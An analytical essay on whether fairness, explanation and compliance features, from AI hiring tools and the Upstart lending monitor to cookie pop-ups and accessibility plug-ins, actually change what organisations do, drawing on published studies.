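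Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and about 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so letting it decide without a person would have been the most accurate option.

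Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer law school admission questions. After screening, they kept about 100 people for each version of each task. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence level, but no explanation.

On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing just the AI's confidence score. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Even explanations written by a human expert made no significant difference.

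Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explaining its top answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the law school questions, but raised it on the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help.

Crowdworkers judging beer reviews are a poor stand-in for recruiters, but the result is not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Explanations made no significant difference.

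### Newer trials

Newer evidence at first appears more favorable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. The improvement was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

This doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger improvement, because experiments that included them may have differed in other ways. The paper also reports no similar link between explanations and whether the human-AI combination did better than the better of the two alone. In the experiments that allowed this comparison, the combination still scored 0.35 standard deviations lower.

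A trial from November 2026 suggests how explanations can raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a written explanation. The last row of this table combines the first two, weighted by how often the AI was right and wrong:

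| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points because people followed more of the good advice. People didn't get better at catching errors, and the small drop in the second row could be due to chance. Those who received explanations still accepted more than 60% of the wrong advice and were less accurate than the AI alone.

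Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that showed separate assessments based on the car's photos and its specifications. They arranged the cases so that the AI was right equally often whether these assessments agreed or not. When people could see that the two agreed, they followed more correct advice but caught 25.0% of the AI's errors, down from 37.5%. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference. Both assessments came from the same AI model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

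These experiments measured accuracy rather than fairness between groups, but they suggest a risk for hiring. If explanations make recruiters accept more of a model's recommendations, the final decisions will be more like the model's. With the employer's original model, that would move the interview ratio toward 0.70, which would be an improvement only if the recruiters would have been less fair on their own.

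### When explanations help an operator

Experience with a task seems to help people decide when to trust an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used one design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 90% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right only 69% of the time. A recruiter who has worked in the trade may therefore get more from an explanation than one who hasn't.

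Explanations are also more useful when the operator can check them. If the software reports that an applicant lacks a forklift license, a recruiter can check the résumé. The attribution "−8, months out of work" is harder to use, because the recruiter can confirm the gap but can't tell from the number whether such gaps predict poor work. The explanations in the car trial had a similar weakness, since they described the AI's reasoning without adding evidence about the car.

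The order in which people see information may matter too. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the first two experiments. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because the participants were in separate experiments. Still, the employer could easily have recruiters record their own view of a résumé before they open the score.

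Bansal and colleagues tried another approach, a display that also showed people reasons for the second-best answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. They may have had good reason to doubt the AI without knowing the right answer.

### Explanations on social media

An explanation is useful to the people a model affects if it helps them contest a decision or adapt to it. Both require the explanation to be true and reasonably complete. Researchers have tested whether explanations meet this standard on social media, where they can create their own accounts or ads and compare the explanations with what they know happened.

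*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, a 2018 paper by Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, examined Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. The researchers collected 26,173 ads and their explanations from 35 users, then bought ads aimed at those users. Facebook's explanations for these ads mentioned at most one of the characteristics the researchers had selected, and sometimes suggested ones they had not selected.

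The explanations appeared to favor the most common characteristic, which would let an advertiser hide a sensitive one. If an ad targeted people interested in both football and a rare illness, the explanation might mention only football. It would not help someone find out whether the advertiser had used their health information.

Some of TikTok's explanations were false. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to collect the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. Other reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country, were too general to be of much use.

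Even a true explanation has little practical use if the person can't change anything. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) studied 201 Facebook users and asked a randomly chosen half to select "See less" for ads about either parenting or weight control. Facebook promised that people who did this "won't get as many ads about that topic", but the researchers found no significant reduction. The explanations attached to the remaining ads didn't include the reason users were still seeing them.

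The study can't rule out a small effect, because only 74 people used the control and the researchers followed them for only a few weeks. The researchers had also sent participants who saw no relevant ads to websites about the topic, to imitate people who keep browsing it. That made the test harder for Facebook, but many people who want fewer parenting ads probably do still visit parenting sites.

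Castleman and Korolova suspect that the explanations had become outdated. Facebook built them to report the advertiser's choices, but its AI now chooses much of the audience. An explanation could describe the advertiser's instructions accurately and still leave out most of the reason someone saw the ad. The employer's explanations could have the same gap if they covered how the software scored applicants but not how recruiters chose from the shortlist.

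Controls can work, at least for a while. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok's feed responded when accounts showed they didn't want a topic. The most effective control, "Not Interested", was hard to find in the app. When the accounts stopped objecting, the unwanted topic often came to dominate their feeds again.

### Reasons for refusing credit or a job

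A refused loan matters more than an unwanted ad. US lenders already have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, but this doesn't show that applicants can use them. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews wanted explanations so it could give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed them to answer complaints. The interviews don't show whether explanations help customers correct more errors or get approved later. A better test would be to give some rejected applicants specific reasons and others only general ones, then compare how many in each group successfully challenged the decision or qualified the next time.

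Contesting a decision and adapting to it can require different information. Suppose the employer tells the rejected applicant that months out of work lowered their score. If the file lists 14 months and the true figure is four, the applicant can ask for a correction. If the file is right, they can't undo the gap. To adapt, they would need to know what they could still change, such as how many more points on the skills test would have changed the decision.

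Counterfactual tools are meant to answer that question, but Bhatt and colleagues found that realistic suggestions were hard to generate. Many methods used crude approximations or returned the most similar training example that had received the other decision. The employer's software might therefore point to a successful applicant without an employment gap, which wouldn't help an applicant who has one.

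Someone who suspects discrimination also needs each group's selection rate, which an individual explanation doesn't include.

### Explanations as a right

Some people would defend explanations even if they never changed a decision. They would argue that an employer's decision affects an applicant's life, so a rejected applicant deserves to know the reason, regardless of any effect on accuracy. This is a good reason to provide explanations. A right can be worth having even if few people use it, and an applicant may value knowing why they were rejected even if they don't want to contest the decision.

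But a right to an explanation is worth little unless the explanation is true. The TikTok account that had never commented received a false reason. Treating explanations as a right therefore makes faithfulness more important, so the employer can't meet its obligation with a language model's explanation of a rejection unless it has checked that the explanation reflects what drove the decision.

The purpose also affects how much an explanation should include. Andreou and colleagues point out that a regulator checking for discrimination may need a complete list of the characteristics an advertiser used, but the same list might overwhelm a curious user. An employer could give applicants the main reasons and let them request the full record.

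If the employer adopted explanations to tell people the truth about its decisions, it can achieve that goal without changing who gets an interview, and there would then be no decoupling. If it adopted them to help recruiters make better decisions, and recruiters read them but their decisions don't improve, this is means–ends decoupling, even if applicants are glad to have the reasons.

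## What makes formal structures change practice

Some formal structures do change how people work. The best evidence on when this happens comes from equal-opportunity programs in American companies, because employers adopted similar programs at different times and government records show who held management jobs before and after. Research on share buybacks, pollution and a few closely observed organizations provides further evidence.

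### Making someone responsible

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They took the race and sex of each workplace's managers from employers' yearly reports to the federal government, and surveyed the employers about when they had started each of seven kinds of program.

Three kinds of diversity program gave someone the job of improving the numbers: affirmative action plans, which set yearly goals and usually come with an officer to pursue them; full-time diversity staff, whom some employers appointed; and committees of people from different departments. Diversity training and diversity evaluations, which rate managers on their record, were meant to reduce managers' bias. Networking and mentoring programs were meant to make women and black employees less isolated.

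Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself in other years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between employers, such as one company always having cared more about diversity. They also adjusted for the year, the labor market and changes in the workplace, such as its size. The table shows how the odds of a manager belonging to each group changed after a program began. "No clear change" means the change could be due to chance.

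| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

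These are changes in odds, and some groups started from a very low level. At the average workplace that set up a committee, black women's share of management rose from 1.4% to an estimated 1.8%, and white women's from 23.0% to 26.2%.

Committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. The programs aimed at managers' bias did little overall, and some may have done harm. Yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces had diversity training, while fewer than 20% had a committee and only 11% had full-time staff.

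Making someone responsible for diversity also improved the other programs, though each improved for only one of the three groups. Mentoring raised black women's odds by about 35% where someone was responsible, but made no clear difference to them where nobody was. Networking programs still seemed to lower black men's odds, but by about 5% instead of 16%.

An employer might appoint a diversity manager in the same year that a new chief executive decides to promote more women, and a study could then credit the appointment with the effect of the executive's decision. To check for hidden causes like this, Kalev and colleagues added markers for the period two and three years before each program began, and the estimates barely changed. They also got similar results when they left out workplaces that never adopted the program. These checks can't rule out a cause that arrived at the same time as the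 program, but they make the study much better evidence than a simple comparison of employers with and without the program.

The programs worked no better for early adopters than for late ones, unlike the quality programs in the hospital study. That is encouraging for an employer that adopts fairness testing late.

The study recorded whether a position existed but not how much power it had. Federal rules require affirmative action officers to have authority, resources and access to top management. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed often lacked that authority. An ethics officer who can't delay a release may therefore achieve less than the average diversity manager in this study.

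Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* raises a more basic objection, that employers may sincerely comply with a standard that requires too little. The US Supreme Court came to justify diversity in university admissions by the benefits of a varied student body, not as a remedy for past discrimination, and businesses adopted the same idea. A program can therefore fully meet the standard and leave racial inequality largely in place. The objection doesn't undermine the estimates, which are based on counts of managers, but it may help explain why even the best programs had small effects. Similarly, an officer whose job is to keep a selection-rate ratio above 0.80 has no reason to raise it further once it passes that threshold.

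### Involving managers or controlling them

In *Rage against the Iron Cage*, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) extended this research to 816 workplaces and tried to explain why some reforms backfire. They argued that managers come to support a goal they have helped to pursue, for example by recruiting at historically black colleges. They also argued that managers resist rules that limit what they can decide, such as compulsory job tests, performance ratings and grievance procedures.

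Dobbin and colleagues concluded that some popular reforms intended to stop discrimination "instead activate it", and that some of the most effective reforms remain rare. According to Plitmann, they also found that task forces and managers who oversee hiring were effective, probably because people behave differently when they expect a colleague to judge their decisions.

The data show who became a manager but not what managers were thinking, so the claim that managers resisted is an interpretation. Some older cases make it believable. At a meatpacking company in the 1950s, white managers told black workers they had failed a test that the managers had not scored. In a later discrimination complaint in Ohio, managers testified that they scored multiple-choice tests subjectively and that company policy was to destroy the tests afterward.

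Recruiters could get around a fairness tool in similar ways. If the employer orders them to interview everyone on the retrained model's shortlist, they can hold the interviews and reject the same people as before. They may cooperate more if they help choose which jobs to examine and regularly see their own interview rates for each group. This hasn't been tested directly with AI tools. A few recruiters might also keep the jobs with the worst disparities off the list.

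### Reporting what the organization did

An organization risks little by announcing a policy if nobody can find out whether it follows through. This was true of share buybacks until 2004, and companies with powerful chief executives were especially likely to leave them unfinished. The US securities regulator then began requiring companies to report each quarter how many shares they had bought each month, the average price and how much of the program remained.

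Simkovic, in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, tracked 365 repurchase programs that companies announced in 2004. Twenty months after the announcement, the average program was 80.3% complete, compared with 62.6% for programs from before the rule.

The increase is less certain than it looks because the two figures come from different datasets. The older figure covers programs announced from 1981 to 1990 and listed in a newspaper's index, while the newer one comes from a commercial database that includes smaller companies. The datasets also use different measures of purchases. For the older programs, researchers estimated purchases from falls in the number of shares in circulation. If a company bought 100,000 shares and issued 60,000 to its employees in the same month, the estimate would be only 40,000. This method makes the older programs look less complete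 than they were.

Much also changed between 1990 and 2004. Buybacks grew from $6.6 billion in 1980 to almost $200 billion in 2000, and companies used many of the repurchased shares for employee stock options. More companies may therefore have had a practical reason to finish their buybacks.

The newer sample also leaves out 91 of Simkovic's original 510 announcements because the companies' reports were unavailable or lacked the required figures. If companies that ignored the reporting rule also bought fewer shares, leaving them out would raise the average.

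Simkovic responds to some of these objections with a second study of older programs, announced from 1985 to 1995. It used the same commercial database and a method that tends to overstate purchases. Even so, 18% of companies bought nothing within four years, and another 9% disappeared from the records without buying anything. Completion also fell over time. The study answers the concerns about the sample and the estimates well, but it leaves out programs announced in the eight years before the rule.

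Reporting probably raised completion, but the evidence can't show by how much. A stronger study would follow the same companies before and after the rule, or compare them with similar companies that didn't have to report. Simkovic also admits that the mechanism is unclear, since companies report only after the event. He compares the rule to making poker players show their cards after each hand, which doesn't prevent bluffing but lets the other players remember who bluffed.

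The buyback rule required companies to report how their actions compared with a target they had announced. New York City's bias-audit law doesn't require employers to report how they responded to a low impact ratio. A requirement closer to the buyback rule would have an employer report, for example, that it had tested 18 of its 20 models, found three with ratios below 0.80, retrained two and kept using the third.

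### Inspection and penalties

Checking whether organizations follow a rule can matter more than subjecting them to it. In Kalev and colleagues' data, employers that took a government contract came under federal affirmative action rules, but this alone did not increase the share of women or black people in management. About a third of the contractors later had a federal compliance review. After a review, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 8%, as did the odds that a manager was a black man, with no clear change for black women.

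Discrimination lawsuits also seemed to have an effect. After a lawsuit, the odds rose by 15% for white women and by 3% to 4% for black women and black men. The analysis adjusted for the employer's diversity programs, so those programs don't account for the increases. But inspectors and employees don't choose employers at random. If they choose ones that have recently done badly, some of those might have improved anyway.

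Training seemed to work better under this kind of oversight too. After training began, the odds rose by about 11% for white women and 9% for black men among government contractors. Among other employers, they fell by about 9% for white women and 11% for black women. Kalev and colleagues suggest that contractors did better because they typically had to put someone in charge of compliance.

Research on pollution suggests that inspection and the threat of punishment affect self-regulation differently. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants that had committed to policing their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions,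 perhaps mainly to end the threat, or if they had a poor compliance record.

The chemical industry's self-regulation program, Responsible Care, committed member companies to codes of environmental and safety practice, but at first it had no outside certification and no real penalty for ignoring the codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance no faster than other chemical companies, and perhaps more slowly. A company with a bad record could benefit from the program's reputation without improving its own practices.

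The industry association later made outside certification compulsory. This should make it harder to belong to the program without doing anything, but facilities certified under ISO 14001 also varied in how well they followed that standard. Certification that checks only a company's procedures could leave its emissions unchanged. Similarly, Meta's advertising system met the target in its legal settlement but appears to have done less for ads that the settlement didn't cover.

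### New staff and new leaders

A formal structure adopted for appearances can start to guide decisions when different people take charge of it. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formula for allocating money. Its leaders kept making the decisions themselves and used the formula for show. But to make it look credible, they hired people with the right training, and those people believed in it. As these employees grew in number and influence, the agency began to use the formula to allocate money.

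The change was rougher in *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010), a study of an urban elementary school. The school officially supported accountability, but its teachers were used to running their classrooms as they saw fit. A new principal closed the gap between policy and practice by enforcing the policy, which caused turmoil. Teachers lost routines they had relied on, felt they no longer knew what was expected of them, and fought back.

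Each of these studies covers a single organization, so they show that recoupling can happen but not how often. The agency changed slowly from below, while the school changed quickly from above. At the fictional employer, a data scientist hired to make the fairness dashboard look convincing might eventually insist on using it. That takes years, and reorganizations like those the ethics workers described to Ali and colleagues could easily remove the data scientist first.

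### Whether public promises bind the people who make them

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) defends some of the gaps between companies' words and actions that critics usually treat as hypocrisy. It argues that when a company describes itself as more responsible than it is, employees and outsiders can start to expect the behavior it describes. Managers may come to believe their own words or find it embarrassing to abandon them. If companies could talk only about what they had already achieved, they might aim lower.

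Buybacks are a hard test for this argument. Companies often left them unfinished, even though a buyback announcement is public and usually includes a number, which should bind a company more tightly than a vague statement of values. Responsible Care members also made detailed promises but improved no faster than their competitors. Companies that adopted executive incentive plans for show even became less likely to make other reforms.

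The government agency fits the argument better, since a formula adopted for appearances ended up governing decisions. Even there, the leaders' words affected practice through the people they hired. In the other cases, outsiders had little means of checking whether the organization had kept its promise. Buyback completion apparently rose once outsiders could check.

The theory is also hard to disprove because it sets no deadline. An employer that promised to "work toward fair hiring" and has done nothing after ten years could still describe its policy as an aspiration. If it had promised to test every hiring model by June and publish the results, employees, applicants and journalists could hold it to that promise.

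### Ethics teams at large AI companies

Research on AI companies gives only weak evidence about these conditions. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It reports that all four kept their ethics oversight, but the people doing it lost influence over decisions as competition grew, a pattern Frimpong calls "ethics suppression". He attributes it to shorter deadlines, scattered responsibility and ethics teams that could advise but not decide.

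This is plausible and fits what ethics workers have told other researchers. But Frimpong worked alone and used only public documents and news coverage. He also chose companies partly because they had documented disputes over AI governance, so finding disputes isn't surprising.

The problem is clearest in his treatment of Microsoft, where he found less visible evidence of conflict but still concluded that the company was exposed to the same pressure. If both conflict and its absence count in favor of the theory, the cases can't test it. A better comparison would include a company that faced strong competition but still let its ethics team stop a release.

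### An outside monitor at Upstart

The lending company Upstart is a much better documented case. Its machine learning model assesses applicants for the banks and investors that fund its loans, and considers where applicants went to college. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Five senators wrote to the company, and in December it reached an agreement with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization.

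The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), was private rather than court-ordered. It appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor to test whether Upstart's model harmed any legally protected group. If the model did, the firm would look for a less discriminatory one that predicted equally well. The monitor could recommend changes but could not order them.

Before testing began, Upstart had changed how it used education data. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges.

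The monitor's last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), summarizes more than three years of work. The monitor found no evidence that individual inputs were standing in for race or sex, though its method could not detect combinations of inputs that did. It also found that the model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. This was below the monitor's threshold for concern, which is stricter than the usual 80%, and it triggered a search for alternatives.

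Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It improved the tests it runs before every model update and agreed to look for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below the 0.90 threshold. But it planned to use its newest search method only below 0.80, citing the cost, and it rejected the recommendation that would have determined which alternatives it had to adopt.

### How much accuracy to give up for fairness

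A search for less discriminatory models needs a rule for deciding when one is accurate enough. Developers have usually tuned the existing model to score as well as possible on one measure, so a fairer model will often score at least slightly worse. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes two alternatives in detail:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
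|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor would have accepted an increase in error of up to 10 points, which would allow Model 2 but not Model 4. It based this limit on how much the existing model's score was likely to vary. Suppose the existing model has an error score of 100 but could easily score from 90 to 110 on a new group of borrowers. An alternative that scores 105 is within that range, so the monitor would accept it.

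Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly. If the alternative did about 5 points worse on almost every group of borrowers, Upstart would count that as a real loss of accuracy. This is statistically reasonable, because an unusually difficult group makes both models look worse, and testing them on the same people cancels out much of the luck. The monitor's range can hide a small but consistent difference.

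The monitor replied that a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. To test this, it trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the following quarter. The alternative also beat the simplified model on two of the five subsets of newer loans. Model 2 predicted defaults about as well as Upstart's existing model, although Upstart also needs to predict early repayment.

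This evidence supports the monitor, but not decisively. The experiment with newer loans didn't use Upstart's full model, and some information from those loans had influenced the design of the alternative. It also covered only people Upstart had approved, so it couldn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct.

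Part of the disagreement was about who should bear the cost. More accepted loans would bring Upstart more fees, but its banks and investors would probably earn less from the loans and might take their money elsewhere. Upstart said the monitor's approach would unacceptably reduce accuracy, and that its own could substantially reduce disparities. The monitor did not verify this.

Relman Colfax warned that a lender may rarely or never adopt an alternative model if it has to match the existing one exactly. Even elaborate testing then "risks simply becoming window-dressing". The fictional employer could create the same problem by letting its engineers adopt a retrained model only if it predicted past recruiters' ratings as well as the old one did. That rule would preserve any bias in those ratings.

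The monitorship clearly changed how Upstart tested its models. The final report gives no approval rates from before and after the changes, so it doesn't show whether more Black applicants got loans as a result. Upstart also replaced the model before the monitor had finished studying it, so the monitor could only recommend a method for future versions. When an outside review takes many months, the model will often be replaced before the review is finished.

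Upstart gave the monitor unusual access to its data and allowed public reports, so the outcome is closer to the best a voluntary arrangement can achieve than to a typical one. Inspection and publicity led to real changes in Upstart's procedures, but did not make it accept a rule that could have cost its partners money.

### Penalties in doubt in 2026

The monitor's recommendations depended partly on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a lender can break the law with a neutral-looking model if a less discriminatory one would meet its business needs. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has stopped using that theory under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April.

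The new rule took effect on July 21. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's interpretation. The rule also restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, which Upstart had proposed as another way to reduce disparities.

Lenders may keep testing anyway. According to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, many will likely keep their compliance programs because a later administration could examine past loans, and the time limit for claims is five years. If lenders keep running the tests but stop adopting fairer models, they were probably adopting them largely because of the legal risk.

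The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators who can demand internal records could find out whether a company follows its published policies. It is still unknown whether the inquiry will lead to penalties or change what the companies do.

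## Predicting which AI ethics features will matter

Website owners also buy compliance software, such as ready-made pop-ups to satisfy privacy law and plug-ins to serve visitors with disabilities. Researchers have been able to check what these products do on thousands of sites because anyone can inspect a website without its owner's permission. A company's hiring software is much harder to inspect, so websites are a useful guide to what may happen to AI features after companies buy them.

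### Consent pop-ups

European law requires a website to get consent before it tracks visitors with cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, consent must be freely given, so refusing should be as easy as agreeing. Many sites buy their consent pop-up from a specialist vendor, whose software displays the choices, records the visitor's answer and passes it to advertisers.

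*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular UK sites that used one of the five main vendors of consent pop-ups. Only 11.8% met a minimal version of the legal requirements. The paper also describes a study by Matte, Bielova and Santos, who checked the answer each pop-up stored. Of 560 sites, 54% had at least one violation in how they asked for consent, recorded it or obeyed it.

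The design of a consent pop-up strongly affects what visitors choose. Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people eight designs and found that removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. In a larger field study they cite, acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the boxes were already ticked, which suggests that most people don't change the boxes.

Site owners face defaults too. Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022) installed ten consent pop-up services from five vendors on empty websites and kept the default settings (*On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*). Six of the ten pop-ups made "Accept" more prominent than "Reject", and another showed no "Reject" button at first. One service included 751 advertising companies by default, and owners had to remove any they didn't want by hand.

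Vendors' defaults can also vary by country. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025) compared how 1,793 sites treated visitors from eight places and found that they set almost 12 more cookies on average for a visitor in the United States than for one in the EU. It attributes such differences partly to vendors' regional templates. In every place, at least 96% of the sites had a violation, though a single undeclared cookie was enough to count as one.

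Cookie pop-ups have improved. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites where they detected a pop-up throughout, the share that let visitors either accept or refuse cookies rose from 2.9% in 2018 to 30.7% in 2024. Their software missed about half of all pop-ups, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

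Dimova and colleagues credit regulators and site owners for the change. Refusal buttons were more common in countries whose regulators had published guidance. In 2021, the campaign group noyb contacted 500 sites that used the vendor OneTrust, and 42% fixed their pop-ups within about three months. Sites that built their own pop-ups followed a similar trend to sites that used a vendor's, so the vendors probably weren't the main cause.

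The vendors may still have mattered more than the study concludes. In 2024, 55% of pop-ups from Cookiebot offered a way to refuse, compared with 13% from Cookies Consent and 27% of those that sites built themselves. Careful site owners choosing careful vendors could explain this gap, but Cookiebot's biggest improvement came before the general one in 2022, which would fit a change by the vendor. One of the study's authors works for the French regulator, whose actions the study credits with much of the progress in France.

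A refusal button matters only if the site acts on the refusal. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, tested whether sites do so by visiting 7,896 popular sites from California in late 2025. On some visits, the browser sent a standard signal opting the user out of the sale of their data. California's privacy law requires the businesses it covers to honor this signal. Of the sites that kept a standard record of visitors' choices, about 47% recorded the opt-out. Many of these records never reached advertisers. Even on ordinary visits, 82.7% of advertisers received no record of the visitor's choices.

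After Aziz and Wilson opted out, 57–64% of sites, depending on the opt-out method, loaded fewer tracking pixels, which are tiny images that notify another company of a visit. Only 5–7% of sites stopped loading them. Some of the drop could be due to chance, because ads change from one visit to the next and the study had only one round of ordinary visits for comparison. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, since a site can keep sending data to companies that have agreed not to sell it or use it for their own business. Those agreements are private, so outsiders can't check them.

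### The accessibility plug-in

The company accessiBe sold a plug-in that was supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities. Most customers bought the standard plan, at $490 a year. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, accessiBe claimed that "one line of code" would immediately meet 30% of the international accessibility guidelines and that its AI would deal with the rest within 48 hours.

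The FTC alleged that basic parts of some customers' sites, such as menus, headings, tables and images, remained inaccessible, but it didn't give the share of sites that fell short in its complaint. It also alleged that accessiBe had paid for reviews that looked independent. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on April 21, 2025, required accessiBe to pay $1 million and to have reliable evidence before claiming that its product makes a website compliant.

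Consent pop-ups often failed because someone had set them up badly or the site ignored users' answers. The accessibility plug-in ran as intended and changed web pages without anyone having to read a report. If the FTC was right, customers used the product faithfully and still didn't get accessible websites, an example of means–ends decoupling.

### Defaults, incentives and responsibility

An optional fairness dashboard usually does nothing until someone supplies group data and picks a metric, while a pop-up shows visitors some choice as soon as the owner installs it. Inertia should therefore hurt dashboards more than pop-ups. It should help features that work without any setup, as long as the vendor chose sensible settings.

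Vendors have reason to please the paying customer, who is rarely the person the feature is supposed to protect. Toth and colleagues found consent vendors advertising higher consent rates. One described its product as "Made for Marketers" and its competitors' products as made for compliance or privacy. accessiBe gave web agencies a 20% discount they could keep as a commission, so an agency could profit from recommending the plug-in whether or not it worked. Job applicants don't pay for hiring software, so a vendor may do better with a dashboard that reassures employers than with one that keeps finding problems.

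Fairness features may face less resistance than consent pop-ups. A visitor who refuses tracking can cost the site advertising income, so the site benefits directly from a bad pop-up. An employer that interviews more people from group B may lose nothing and could find better staff. Lending is more like the consent case, because Upstart's partners expected to earn less from the fairer models.

A company that buys a compliance product is still legally responsible for its own website. Under the GDPR, the site owner can face a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for a pop-up the vendor designed. The law firm Fredrikson notes that scores of companies using accessiBe have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites. But a purchase can make each side think the other has handled the problem. The vendor can argue that it only supplies a tool, while the owner assumes that a specialist's default settings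 must be legal. Dimova and colleagues want the law to hold vendors accountable as well, since one vendor's settings affect many sites.

### A formula for the five steps

A simple formula turns the five steps into a prediction. Each term is the chance that a feature completes one step, given that it has completed the step before:

**Chance that a bought feature changes outcomes = chance it is switched on × chance it is then read × chance it is then acted on × chance outcomes then change**

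The figures in this table are invented:

| Design | Switched on | Read | Acted on | Outcomes changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional dashboard | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Dashboard with a release gate | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Of 100 employers that buy the optional dashboard, 60 switch it on, 30 read the results, 12 act on them and six change outcomes. At each step, 40% to 60% of the remaining employers continue, but few complete all four.

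The release gate roughly quadruples the result because it makes reading and acting much harder to avoid. Even a perfect gate, with both middle terms at 1, would raise the result only to 0.30. The result could go higher only if more employers switched the feature on or their actions worked more often.

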